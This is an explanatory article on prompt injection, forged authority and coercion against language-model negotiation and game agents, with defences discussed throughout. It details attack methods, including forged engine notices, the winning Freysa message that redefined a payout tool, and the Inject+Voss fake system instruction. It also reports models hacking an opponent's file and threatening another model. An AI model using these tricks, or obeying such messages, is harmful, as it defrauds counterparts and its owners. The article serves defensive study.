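# Hostile messages to language-model game agents: overridden instructions, false authority, coercion, and the defences

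## How a language-model agent plays a game that allows messages

A language-model game agent is a program that gives a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) the text of a game and submits the model's reply as its move. Researchers use these agents to compare models at bargaining, voting and bluffing, often in public tournaments. Companies have also taken an interest in automated bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts.

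Many of these games have a message channel, through which players can send one another free text. An agent can hardly ignore it, since much of a negotiation consists of offers, promises and threats. So whatever the opponent writes becomes input to the agent's model. Instead of arguing for a better deal, the opponent may order the agent to disregard its owner's instructions, pose as the game's organiser, or threaten the agent until it concedes.

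A simple sale with made-up numbers illustrates this. A seller agent has an item that costs it 40, and a buyer values the item at 100. Neither knows the other's number. They exchange messages and offers for a few rounds. If they agree on a price, the seller earns the price minus 40 and the buyer earns 100 minus the price. If they don't, both earn 0. The seller's reservation value, the worst deal it should accept, is therefore a price of 40, which earns it the same as no deal. Any price between 40 and 100 is better than no deal for both players. The rules don't set the price, so the players settle it by talking. They normally agree on a price near 70, which earns each of them about 30.

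### One turn, step by step

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source collection of text games whose main loop takes only a few lines of code. The loop gets from the game whose turn it is and what that player sees, sends that text to the player's agent, returns the agent's answer to the game, and repeats until the game ends. One pass for the seller looks like this.

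1. The engine, the program that runs the game, sends the game text. The engine holds the full state, including things the seller must not see, such as the buyer's 100. It writes out the seller's view: the rules, the cost of 40, the offers so far and the buyer's latest message. Say the buyer has just offered 55 and added that another shop sells the same item for 50.

2. The agent's program joins this text to the owner's instructions. *LLMArena* (2024), a test-bed with seven games, has a typical layout: a system prompt (text that steers the model's behaviour) with the role and the rules, then a description of the current state, including the opponent's actions and the legal moves, then a request to choose a move in a fixed format. The owner does not always write all of the instructions. In the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, entrants wrote prompts for their agents and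 the organisers merged these with standard text about the exercise, including a reminder that the agent could walk away.

3. The model replies with text: perhaps some reasoning, a message for the buyer and a counter-offer of 80. Nothing guarantees that the reply contains a legal move. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, the account of a 2025 competition between game agents, define an agent's possible actions as every piece of text a model could generate, with the valid moves as a subset.

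4. Code extracts a move. It might look for a price in square brackets, find 80 and disregard the rest. This is deterministic parsing: fixed code gives the same result for the same text and follows no instructions in it. If the code finds no valid move, the engine or the agent may play a fallback move instead.

5. The engine applies the move. It records the offer of 80, puts the seller's message into the buyer's next view, and the buyer's turn begins.

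Only step 3 needs a language model. Ordinary code handles the rest, and in a basic agent it copies the buyer's message from the channel to the model without checking it.

### One stream of text

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that this sequence contains system instructions, user requests, dialogue history, outside documents and the model's own reasoning. Developers mark the parts with role tags such as "system", "user" or "tool", which also indicate rank. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat text from a tool, such as a web page, as information and not as instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, describe the same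 arrangement in agents that use tools, where outside text enters the sequence that contains the system prompt and the role tags.

Games also merge text from different sources before the agent's program builds the prompt. In an opening view of a three-player game in *MINDGAMES*, lines from the engine begin with [−1], lines from the other players begin with [0] or [1], and all of them form one block of text. If the agent's program pastes that block into the user's part of the prompt, the true rules and the opponents' messages get the same role tag, so the ranking of roles the model has learnt doesn't help it tell them apart. The only remaining marker is the bracketed number, which an opponent can type into a message.

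Game messages make prompt injection possible, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the system's user is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the user is innocent and the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent retrieves. A hostile game message is indirect by origin, because the agent's owner did not write it. But if the agent puts the whole game text in the user's turn, the message has the same position and rank as a direct injection.

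Evidence from Ye and colleagues suggests that role tags help less than one would hope. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on passages that differed only in their role tags. They then wrapped a short conversation about gardening in user tags, including passages of the model's own earlier reasoning. The probe gave those reasoning passages an 85 percent probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2 percent probability of being user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the label. The detailed case study uses one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though a check on further models, with user-like text inside tool tags, gave similar results. The work did not involve games or test whether a model confuses an opponent with a game engine, but that confusion seems at least as likely, since engine and opponent often don't have different tags.

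Ye and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might resist an injected order. It might detect that the text comes from a low-ranking source, in which case the wording hardly matters. Or it might match the order to attacks seen in training, and then a new wording may get through. They argue that current defences rely mostly on the second. An agent that resists well-known attacks may therefore have little protection against an opponent who invents a new one.

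Agents usually include the history of the game in each new prompt, so a message the opponent sent in round one can still be in the prompt in round five. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that makes a separate model call to imitate the opponent, and that call's prompt also contains the negotiation history from both sides. A hostile message would then reach two model calls.

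### What the opponent can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what it controls. For tool-using agents, Ying and colleagues assume an adversary who can change the inputs that reach the agent but cannot change the agent, its system instruction or its tools. Zhan and colleagues let their attacker control only the text of a single tool result.

The opponent controls its own messages and moves. It cannot change the agent's code, the owner's instructions, the engine or the rules, and it cannot see the agent's prompt. It may well know that it faces a language model and know roughly how people build such agents. An adaptive opponent can also change its messages after seeing how the defence responds, and a negotiation of several rounds gives it several tries.

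Its aim is a higher payoff for itself. This matters because it rules out some behaviour. A buyer who wants to earn as much as possible has no reason to crash the seller agent, since no deal pays the buyer 0 as well. (Tournaments complicate this a little, because a rival's bad result can improve one's own ranking.)

The aim also makes the attack harder to spot than an attack on a tool-using agent. There the attacker typically wants the agent to call a tool that the user never asked for, such as one that sends out private files, and a monitor can look for that call. The buyer only wants the seller to accept 45. That move is legal, the price is above cost, and an honest seller in a weak position might accept it, so checking the move against the rules would not reveal the attack.

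### Where bluffing ends and an attack begins

Lying is a normal part of many of these games. Guertler and colleagues list bluffing, persuasion and deception among the skills that TextArena exercises. In Secret Mafia, one of the games in *MINDGAMES*, two of the six players have a secret role and benefit from hiding it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, also in *MINDGAMES*, players chat freely and then each privately chooses to cooperate or defect. The rules allow a player to promise to cooperate and then defect, which earns that player 5 and the other player 0 if the other cooperates. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them does not lower the sender's score or bind the sender to do what they said.

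The buyer's claim that another shop sells the item for 50 is part of ordinary bargaining, even if the shop does not exist. It is a statement about the world, made in the buyer's own name, and the seller is free to doubt it. If the seller agent believes it and lowers its price to 60, the buyer has bargained better.

Suppose the buyer's message copies the layout of the engine's lines and announces that the seller's cost has fallen to 20, or tells the model to disregard its owner's instructions and accept the next offer. The first message works only if the model mistakes the buyer's words for the engine's, and the second only if the model takes an order from someone with no authority to give one. Neither tries to win the argument about price. A useful check is to imagine a human seller who receives the same words on a note from the buyer. The shop story might well persuade that seller, but the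 forged notice would not, because the seller can see that the buyer wrote it.

One of the 253 participants in the negotiation contest that Vaccaro and colleagues ran entered an agent called "Inject+Voss", which used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It then pushed back on any offer that fell short of what they had disclosed. Across roughly 120,000 negotiations, it claimed more value for itself than any other agent. But its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 percent, which hurt its overall ranking because the contest counted both. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how often the trick would work on current models. It does show that an injection can help the attacker without ordering a concession, because a buyer who gets the seller agent to disclose its cost can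 offer slightly more than that and hold firm.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, distinguished hacking from ordinary play in TextArena games. They gave the models a mock file system containing a file whose contents the environment inserted into the opponent's game text every turn. Writing to that file counted as a hack, an attempt "to manipulate the opponent rather than outplaying it". Seven of the twelve models never did it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31.4 percent of its runs of three games. These hacks are easy to classify because the file is not part of the game, but a message channel is, so a message has to be judged by what it says and whom its sender claims to speak for.

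Some messages are hard to judge this way. Suppose the buyer states, in its own name, that the rules oblige a seller to accept any offer above cost in the final round. This is a lie told by a player, and a careless human might believe it. But the buyer has no say over the rules, and the lie is more convincing because it arrives in the same block of text as the real rules. One could reasonably call it a bluff, since the buyer doesn't hide who is speaking and the seller can check the rules. A game's organiser might still prefer to forbid it.

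Most threats are legitimate play. "Forty-five or I walk" is ordinary bargaining, although an agent that gives in to it loses just as much as one that obeys a forged notice. The size of an agent's loss therefore doesn't show whether the message broke the rules.

### Measuring the harm

The harm of hostile messages is the payoff the agent loses compared with play against the same opponent without them:

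harm = average payoff without hostile messages − average payoff with hostile messages

Hostile messages here are orders to override instructions, false claims of authority, and threats or pressure meant to force a concession. Both halves of the comparison include ordinary haggling and bluffing. The seller normally earns 30.

| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at 70 | 30 | 0 |
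| Sale at 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Sale at 41, after the seller discloses its cost | 1 | 29 |
| No deal | 0 | 30 |
| Sale at 30, below cost | −10 | 40 |

People tend to forget the fourth row. A seller agent that breaks off talks at the first suspicious line hasn't obeyed the attacker, but it loses everything it would normally have earned. Security research on tool-using agents has found the same problem, which is missed if only successful attacks are counted. In tests by Ying and colleagues, a detector called DataSentinel, which stops the run when it flags an input, held the success rate of direct injections below 4 percent. It also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack to between 0 and about 3 percent, compared with 89 percent when there was no attack.

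The definition also applies to games without prices. In Secret Mafia a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so an agent whose win rate falls from 50 to 40 percent under hostile messages has an average score 0.2 lower per game. The definition also distinguishes a strong opponent from a dishonest one. A buyer who bargains the seller down to 60 by skill alone does so with or without hostile messages, so the difference is zero.

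The averages matter because the same agent can reach different prices in the same situation. If sales without hostile messages range from 50 to 90, one sale at 55 doesn't show that a hostile message lowered the price. The comparison also needs an opponent that plays the same way apart from the hostile messages. This is easy to arrange with a scripted buyer but hard with a stranger's agent in a live tournament.

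## Messages that give orders or claim authority

A buyer that wants to pay 45 instead of 70 can attack the seller agent with two kinds of message. In an instruction override, the buyer orders the model to ignore the owner's instructions and do something else. In impersonation of authority, the buyer pretends to be the game's organiser, the game engine, the model's developer or the seller's owner. Real attacks often combine the two, but they exploit different weaknesses, so a model that has learnt to refuse a stranger's orders may still accept a forged notice as real.

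### Orders to drop the owner's instructions

In an override, the buyer presents its own wish as the agent's new task. This works on a model that acts on whatever text came last, even if the buyer doesn't hide that it wrote the message.

Models are prone to following an opponent's orders because developers train them to carry out requests. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article on the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, Walsh notes that a person would likely find a counterpart's request for private information inappropriate, while a model may comply because it exists to follow instructions. Models also need to let later requests replace earlier ones to be useful in a chat, since a user who asks for a formal letter and then for a friendlier one wants the second. In a typical game prompt, the opponent's newest message appears near the end, about where a user's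 revised request would be.

If the order works, the seller can go wrong in several ways:

- It reveals its limit, and the buyer then offers 41 and won't go higher.
- It accepts a bad offer. At 45 the seller earns 5.
- It resigns. This gains the buyer nothing in the sale, but in a game that one player wins and the other loses, the opponent's resignation is as good as a victory.
- It breaks the reply format. The model writes something other than a price in square brackets, the code finds no move, and the engine plays a fallback. The buyer gains if, for example, the seller loses its last chance to make a counter-offer. A model can also break the format while refusing, if it spends its whole reply objecting to the order and never names a price.

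Disclosure is probably the hardest of these to notice afterwards, because every later offer looks like ordinary bargaining.

### Messages in someone else's name

An impersonating buyer may copy the layout of the engine's lines, sign as the organiser, or claim to pass on a message from the seller's owner. The message doesn't have to contain an order. For example, the buyer may forge a notice that the seller's cost has fallen to 20 when it is still 40. The agent follows its owner's instruction never to sell below cost, but it now sells at 30 and records a profit of 10 when it has lost 10.

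The buyer relies here on how a model works out who is speaking. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a passage influenced that judgment more than its role tag did. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar weakness in multi-agent systems. Traditional distributed systems use cryptography to establish who sent a message, but agents often infer this from the conversation and from descriptions of one another's roles, both of which an attacker can forge. Models also tend to give extra weight to text that sounds official, presumably because text that looked like a system notice in their training usually was one.

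A forged message can also cause any of the four errors. The buyer can pose as the organiser and ask the seller to state its limit for the record, or announce that the match is over and ask it to confirm. It can also pose as the engine and announce a maximum price of 45, or a new reply format that the seller's code can't read. Telling the agent never to take orders from the buyer deals with the override but not with forged messages, because the model attributes them to someone else.

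### The Freysa game

In November 2024, entrants in a public game used both techniques to try to win money. The software developer Willison (2024) recorded the rules and outcome in *0xfreysa/agent*. Freysa was a language model that guarded a prize pool, and anyone could pay in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, to send it a message. The model had a tool that would transfer the pool to the sender and end the game, which entrants tried to make it use. The price of a message rose during the game, reaching $444.36 by the end. In total, 195 participants sent 482 messages, and the winner received a prize worth about $45,000.

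At the final price, a message was a good bet for anyone who thought it had more than a 1 percent chance of success. Attackers therefore had a reason to keep trying after hundreds of failures, and the first success emptied the pool.

Willison extracted what he thinks was the winning conversation from the site's code. The sender had formatted the last message to look like the end of one session and the start of another with administrator access. In it, the sender told the model not to refuse or explain itself, and gave a new, false description of its tools in which the payout tool was for incoming money. The sender then offered to contribute $100. A model that believed this would use the payout tool to receive the contribution, and would pay out the whole pool.

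The message restated the model's duty to protect the money and changed only what the model believed the tool did. As with the forged cost notice, the model could follow its instructions and still hand over what they protected.

Freysa's entrants could read the system prompt and the source code, which a game opponent usually can't, so they knew which tool to redefine. But Freysa's model had an easier task than the seller agent, because it could refuse every request for money, whereas a seller that refuses every offer earns 0.

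### Injection in a negotiation tournament

The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in February 2025 is the closest thing to a field test with agents that bargain for a payoff. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2026. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, submitted an agent for a sale they had not seen, of a used table, and revised their prompts after seeing how it did. In the final round the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each agent met every other agent twice. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations between 451 different agents.

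The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value both sides created together, the impression it left on its counterpart, and how few messages it needed. In the price negotiations, as in the example sale, a seller's claimed value was the price minus what it could get elsewhere, or 0 if the talks failed.

The agent called "Inject+Voss" opened its attack with what looked like a system instruction, according to MIT Sloan (2026), the business school that announced the publication. The message asked the counterpart to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and falsely assured it that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This is mainly impersonation, but the false assurance also removes the reason to refuse. The counterpart's owner may well have told it not to show its limit to the other side, and writing the limit where the other side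 can't read it seems to respect that wish. In the example sale, the seller might list 90, 70 and 45, and the buyer would then know to hold out for 45.

In the later version of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues call the agent one of the best at claiming value but place it in the bottom 12 percent for counterparts' ratings, up from the bottom 4 percent in the earlier version. Many games score only the payoff, and in those the poor ratings would not have lowered its score.

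One successful injection agent is not enough to estimate a success rate. The paper describes no other in comparable detail, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they did not test such tactics systematically. The negotiations were also single encounters. In a repeated game, a counterpart that remembered the first meeting could refuse to deal with the agent again.

The competition also showed how openly aggressive agents did without tricks. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and force). Across all negotiations, warm agents claimed more value than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more points in these negotiations, but they failed to reach a deal more often.

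The agent "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. The agent "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it learnt to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Jared Curhan, who led the work with Vaccaro, cautions in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

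Counterparts could recognise ruthlessness and leave. They evidently didn't recognise the injection often enough to protect themselves, though they rated the experience badly afterwards. This gives a payoff-seeking opponent some reason to prefer a disguised request to open aggression, but a single injection agent is weak evidence for that.

### How often the messages work

Two benchmarks (standard sets of tests) do give success rates for attacks on teams of agents that cooperate on a user's task. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built teams of four agents for work in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and ran them on ten models. Their impersonation attack added a phrase falsely attributing the user's request to an administrator or another authority. The attack succeeded if the team carried out the harmful action in the request. Each model faced 50 impersonation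 cases for every way of organising the team.

Impersonation succeeded in 82 percent of cases on average in a design called Swarm, where the agents decide among themselves who acts next. In two other designs from the same toolkit, one with a lead agent and one with a fixed order of turns, the averages work out at about 78 and 80 percent. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that agents prioritise instructions from perceived authorities, even when the instructions are malicious. They may be right, but the six attacks they compare don't include the same requests without the false attribution, so the results can't show how much it added. The agents often carried out openly malicious requests anyway.

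Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an attack that adds a malicious instruction to the user's request. In Swarm, two models resisted these plain orders better than false authority. The plain orders worked on GPT-4 in 56 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for false authority, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash in 30 percent, compared with 52 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed the opposite pattern in the design with a lead agent, where it obeyed 84 percent of the plain orders and 44 percent of those with a false attribution.

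The second benchmark, BAD-ACTS, can be used to compare a fixed override with an attacker that can talk to the other agents. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, collected 238 harmful actions in five settings: travel planning, personal assistance, financial journalism, programming and debate. In one attack, they turned one agent into an adversary that kept playing its role while trying to persuade the others to carry out the harmful action. In another, they added a fixed sentence to the user's input telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and perform the action. In a third, they put a similar sentence into a tool's output. The table gives the success rates in percent for the models tested against all three attacks.

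| Model | Adversarial agent | Fixed override in the user's input | Fixed override in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 64 | 31 |
| Mistral | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| Command-R | 49 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

(The last column leaves out the debate setting, which has no tools.)

Nöther and colleagues report that the fixed message in the user's input was less successful than the adversarial agent in almost all settings, and they take this as a sign that agents manipulate better than static attacks do. In their results, however, the adversarial agent came out ahead in only nineteen of the thirty combinations of model and setting, and in personal assistance the fixed message did better on all six models. The scoring also favoured the adversarial agent. They gave each member of the team a turn as the adversary and counted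 a success if any one of them completed the action, so the adversary had several attempts at each action. An opponent in a negotiation of several rounds also has several attempts, so a test with one fixed message probably understates the danger.

The larger Llama model gave in to the adversarial agent more often than the smaller one, and GPT-4.1 gave in more often than GPT-4o-mini (76 against 62 percent). Nöther and colleagues think reasoning helps, because Qwen3, a reasoning model, gave in only 13 percent of the time in the debate setting. But Qwen3 obeyed the fixed override 41 percent of the time in the same setting, so the ability to spot a bad argument may not help much against a message that contains no argument.

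One category of harm in BAD-ACTS, refusing to answer the user's query without a good reason, is close to a resignation. Adversarial agents caused such refusals in 26 percent of cases with Qwen3 and in 96 percent with Llama 70B and GPT-4.1. Nöther and colleagues also tried a monitoring agent, a form of screening, which cut the adversary's success by 27 to 63 percent, depending on the model.

Neither TAMAS nor BAD-ACTS tests competitive games, so it's hard to say whether game agents would be easier or harder to fool than the agents they do test. Game agents should be harder to fool because a seller expects the buyer to look after itself, and the owner can say so in the instructions, while members of a cooperating team have good reason to trust one another. But both benchmarks test actions that a model's safety training may lead it to refuse, such as deleting files or spreading false information,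 and that training gives a model no reason to refuse to sell for 45.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The most direct defence against an override is a model that gives the owner's instructions priority over other text, which developers try to produce through training. They rank texts by role tag, with their own rules at the top, and prepare examples in which texts of different rank conflict. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to keep a number secret, while a lower-ranked web page orders it to print the number. Training rewards the reply the model would have given if the page had contained no order. Other examples contain no conflict, such as a user asking for the answer in French, and training rewards following the lower-ranked request. Without these examples, the model could learn to ignore its users altogether.

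In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a method of this kind called the "instruction hierarchy", and the company presented GPT-4o-mini, released that July, as the first model to use it. The owner of a seller agent would put the agent's instructions in the system prompt and the buyer's messages in the lowest-ranking role that the model's interface offers. The model should then treat an order to accept 45 only as a statement that the buyer would like to pay 45.

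GPT-4o-mini is also the model that Inject+Voss tricked in the negotiation competition. In TAMAS it carried out 78 to 98 percent of the falsely attributed requests, depending on how Kavathekar and colleagues organised the team. It might have done worse without the training, but there are reasons to expect gaps even in a model that has learnt well which instructions take priority.

The first is that a text's rank depends on where it appears. Kavathekar and colleagues put their false attributions inside the user's request, so the claims had the user's rank and the model had little reason to discount them. An agent that pastes the whole game text into the user's turn gives its opponent the same advantage. Orders that arrive through a tool tend to fail more often. In the TAMAS design with a lead agent, injected orders succeeded 82 percent of the time in the user's request and 27 percent of the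 time through a tool or another outside source. The table above shows a similar drop for the two Llama models and Command-R, but almost none for Qwen2.5. (In BAD-ACTS, one agent also had to pass the tool's order on to another, so position isn't the only difference.) These results are a good reason to keep the opponent's messages out of the user's turn, though some orders will still get through.

Ranking orders by authority settles conflicts between them, but a false statement of fact may not conflict with any order. The winning message in Freysa left the duty to protect the money in place. Inject+Voss asked for the private offers and promised to keep them private. The forged cost notice leaves the seller's instruction about cost unchanged. In each case, a model that followed the ranking perfectly could still do the wrong thing.

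An owner can partly defend against forged notices by stating in the system prompt that the cost stays at 40 for the whole game, that the real organiser never writes through the message channel, and that everything in the channel comes from the buyer, whatever name it carries. A forged notice then contradicts the system prompt, so the model's training on such conflicts can apply. The owner has to check that the game really works this way, or the agent will ignore a genuine notice. These lines are easy to add, but a model can still fail to apply them.

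The model also has to recognise where a text comes from, and the findings of Ye and colleagues cast doubt on whether it does so reliably. Most owners can't improve this, since they rent a model from its developer. An owner with an open model could train it further on game messages, but that could teach it to distrust honest offers too.

### Tests on games in 2026

TAMAS and BAD-ACTS used models from 2025 or earlier, and the competition used one from 2024, so their success rates may well overstate how easily the same messages work on the best models of 2026. The causes of the vulnerability depend less on a model's age, because agents still merge the owner's text and the opponent's into one sequence.

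*CriticaLLM* (2026) tests language models as game masters that judge whether a player's action is allowed in a tabletop role-playing game. The researchers attacked the judge with eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, humour, claims that an action is common in other games, and lies about the state of the game or the rules. They wrote ten prompts of each kind and sent each one 20 times to every model. Most often, the judge spotted the attack and refused the forbidden action. This is encouraging because a buyer can also lie about the rules. But the result may not apply to a seller, who has to reach an agreement with the player who is lying, while the judge only has to check what players say.

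In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), several agents play a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by all choosing the same risky option but can fall back on a safe one. The agents report in turn, each reading the earlier reports before publishing its choice, a level of confidence and a one-sentence reason. The experimenters corrupt some agents' reports and don't tell the others how many or which. The corrupted reports give false information about what a player will do, but they don't give orders or claim authority. Neither study sends a player agent an override or a forged notice from the organiser, so they don't measure how often a current model would obey one. The stag hunt does reproduce one part of the seller's problem. Its agents can check a report only against their system prompt and the public transcript, and the seller has little more to go on when a line appears that looks like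 the engine's.

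## Threats and pressure to concede

A buyer can also push the seller agent down to 45 by threatening to leave, claiming that time is running out, insulting the agent or opening with an absurdly low offer. These tactics are examples of coercion to concede, which means using threats or pressure to make an agent resign, accept a bad offer or give up a vote, without posing as someone else or pretending to change its instructions.

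Unlike an agent that obeys an override, an agent that gives in to coercion still pursues its owner's goal, but it misjudges which move will earn the most. Its reasoning may be sound except that it accepts the threat as true. If the buyer really will leave unless it gets the item for 45, then selling earns 5 and refusing earns 0. Training a model to rank its instructions doesn't help here, because the threat doesn't conflict with any of them.

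*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines coercion more narrowly, as changing the incentives attached to another agent's options by threatening and imposing costs. Persuasion offers arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, and deception gives the target false facts. By these definitions, a false deadline is deception, and a very low first offer is closer to persuasion. Both belong in this section because they are used for the same purpose as a threat, and real messages often combine these tactics.

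### When conceding is the right move

A concession can be the correct move rather than a sign that an attack has worked. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $100 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse small offers because they find them unfair, but a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. A proposer who knows this should offer $1. An agent that accepts the $1 has played correctly, so a test that counts every small share as a successful attack would wrongly fail it.

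The example sale becomes an ultimatum game in the last round if the buyer makes the final offer. Refusing 45 then earns the seller 0, so it should accept, and it should accept 41 as well. With rounds still to play, refusing leaves the seller a chance of a better price, so the condition is:

accept if: price − 40 ≥ expected payoff from refusing

Suppose the buyer offers 45 early on and threatens to leave if the seller refuses. Let q be the probability that the buyer would carry out the threat. If it stays, the seller can expect the usual price of 70, which earns 30. Refusing therefore earns (1 − q) × 30 on average, while accepting earns 5, so accepting is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If the buyer offers 60 instead, accepting earns 20 and the threshold drops to one third. Taking 60 under threat may therefore be a good decision, but taking 45 makes sense only if the buyer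 is very likely to leave.

The worst the buyer can do is end the talks, which leaves the seller with 0, so no threat can justify a price below 40. But in a war game where players can destroy one another's resources, a player may benefit from giving something up to avoid a larger loss.

A seller that will meet the same buyer again has a further reason to refuse. If it accepts 45 whenever the buyer threatens to leave, the buyer will learn to make that threat every time. By refusing, the seller gives up 5 today but may earn 30 in each later sale. This reason disappears if the two agents meet only once or if the buyer keeps no memory of earlier games.

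Refusing too often can also lose deals, as it did for the ruthless agents in the negotiation competition when others walked away. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), early models played an ultimatum game with up to eight rounds of offers. Proposers tended to earn less against GPT models than against Claude models, and games with a GPT model as responder also ended more often without a deal, which paid both players 0. Good play doesn't require long haggling either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, uses a theoretical benchmark in which rational players agree within two rounds whenever both can gain.

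### Threats and deadlines

How seriously the seller should take a threat depends on whether the buyer can carry it out and would benefit from doing so. The buyer can leave, but leaving earns it 0 and paying 70 earns it 30, so after a refusal it does better to stay and keep talking. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible.

A real alternative would change this. If the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 50, it would have no reason to pay more than 50 here, and the seller should settle for slightly less. A buyer might therefore invent another shop. In the example sale, though, the buyer gets 0 if there is no deal, so a seller that knows this rule can dismiss the claim.

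It is harder to judge a threat's credibility from payoffs when the opponent is a program. Its owner may have instructed it to walk away after one refusal, even if staying would give it a better payoff. The instruction makes the threat credible because the agent won't reconsider. But the seller can't see the instruction, and a buyer without one can send the same message. The seller can only estimate q, perhaps from how similar agents behaved in earlier games.

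Some threats would do little or no harm to the sender if carried out. In Secret Mafia, a player might threaten to vote against anyone who doesn't support its choice. The player has to vote for someone anyway, so this threat is more believable than a buyer's threat to leave. If several players back the threat, giving up a preferred vote may be the target's best way to stay in the game.

An empty threat is a threat to do something the sender has no power to do. The buyer might threaten to have the seller disqualified, to report it to its developer or to get it shut down. None of these is a move in the game, so none should affect the price the seller accepts. If the buyer also poses as an official who has this power, the message is impersonation as well. Empty threats may also come from agents whose owners never asked for them. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a test described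 on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures how far a model goes when another model refuses a task, on a nine-step scale from reframing the task to threatening the other model's existence. The acting model's instructions don't tell it to apply pressure.

False deadlines may be most dangerous for an agent that reasons well. If the buyer claims that this is the last round when three remain, a seller that believes it will follow the logic of the ultimatum game and accept 41, which would be correct if the claim were true. The defence is to take the round number from the game engine, never from the buyer. The seller can't check a claim that the buyer's own offer will expire, but it can ask why a buyer who gains from a deal at 45 now would refuse the same deal a round later.

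Early models were probably easy to mislead in this way because they had trouble keeping track of the game. Bianchi and colleagues found that models struggled with the rule that a game ends once a player formally accepts a trade. The researchers reduced such errors by having each model write down which turn it was on.

### Insults, pleading and extreme first offers

Bianchi and colleagues report that language-model agents can win substantially more often by acting aggressively, even though an insult changes neither player's payoff and a rational seller would ignore it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 play one another in ultimatum games, resource exchanges and sales on their platform, NegotiationArena. They gave some agents a personality, such as "cunning and sly", which led GPT-4 to mock the other side's offers. Agents that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs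 by 20 percent against a standard GPT-4.

In one of their ultimatum games, the proposer offered $50 of its $100. The other agent ridiculed the offer and the proposer's negotiating skills, and the proposer raised its offer to $60. The ridicule may not have caused the increase, because GPT-4 made the same concession without any pressure in another game. There it had also offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a confused proposal that broke the rules. GPT-4 recognised the mistake, explained it, and then offered $60 anyway.

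Another weakness of the win rates is that they exclude ties, including games without a deal. Bianchi and colleagues define a win as ending with more than the other player, so an aggressive agent can raise its win rate while driving away some of its opponents. An owner who wants to know how much an agent loses by insulting opponents needs its average payoff over all games.

The models may have given in because developers train them to be helpful and to placate unhappy users. That would also explain why pleading worked. But Bianchi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and all four models date from 2023.

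Anchoring is the effect of an extreme first offer on later ones. Suppose a seller always asks for 80 and then splits the difference. A buyer who opens at 55 pays 67.50, while one who opens at 5 pays 42.50, so the lower opening loses the seller 25 without any threat or lie. The seller learns almost nothing from the low offer about what the buyer would pay, since any buyer can open at 5.

Anchoring still affects more recent models. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied bargaining over several attributes at once, where each side cares more about some attributes than others. Early in their reasoning, the agents could accurately infer what the other side valued, but they didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better deals. Opening offers shaped the final agreements far more than the agents' priorities did. Requiring agents to state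 what they wanted in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An owner probably can't remove anchoring by telling the agent to bargain more carefully.

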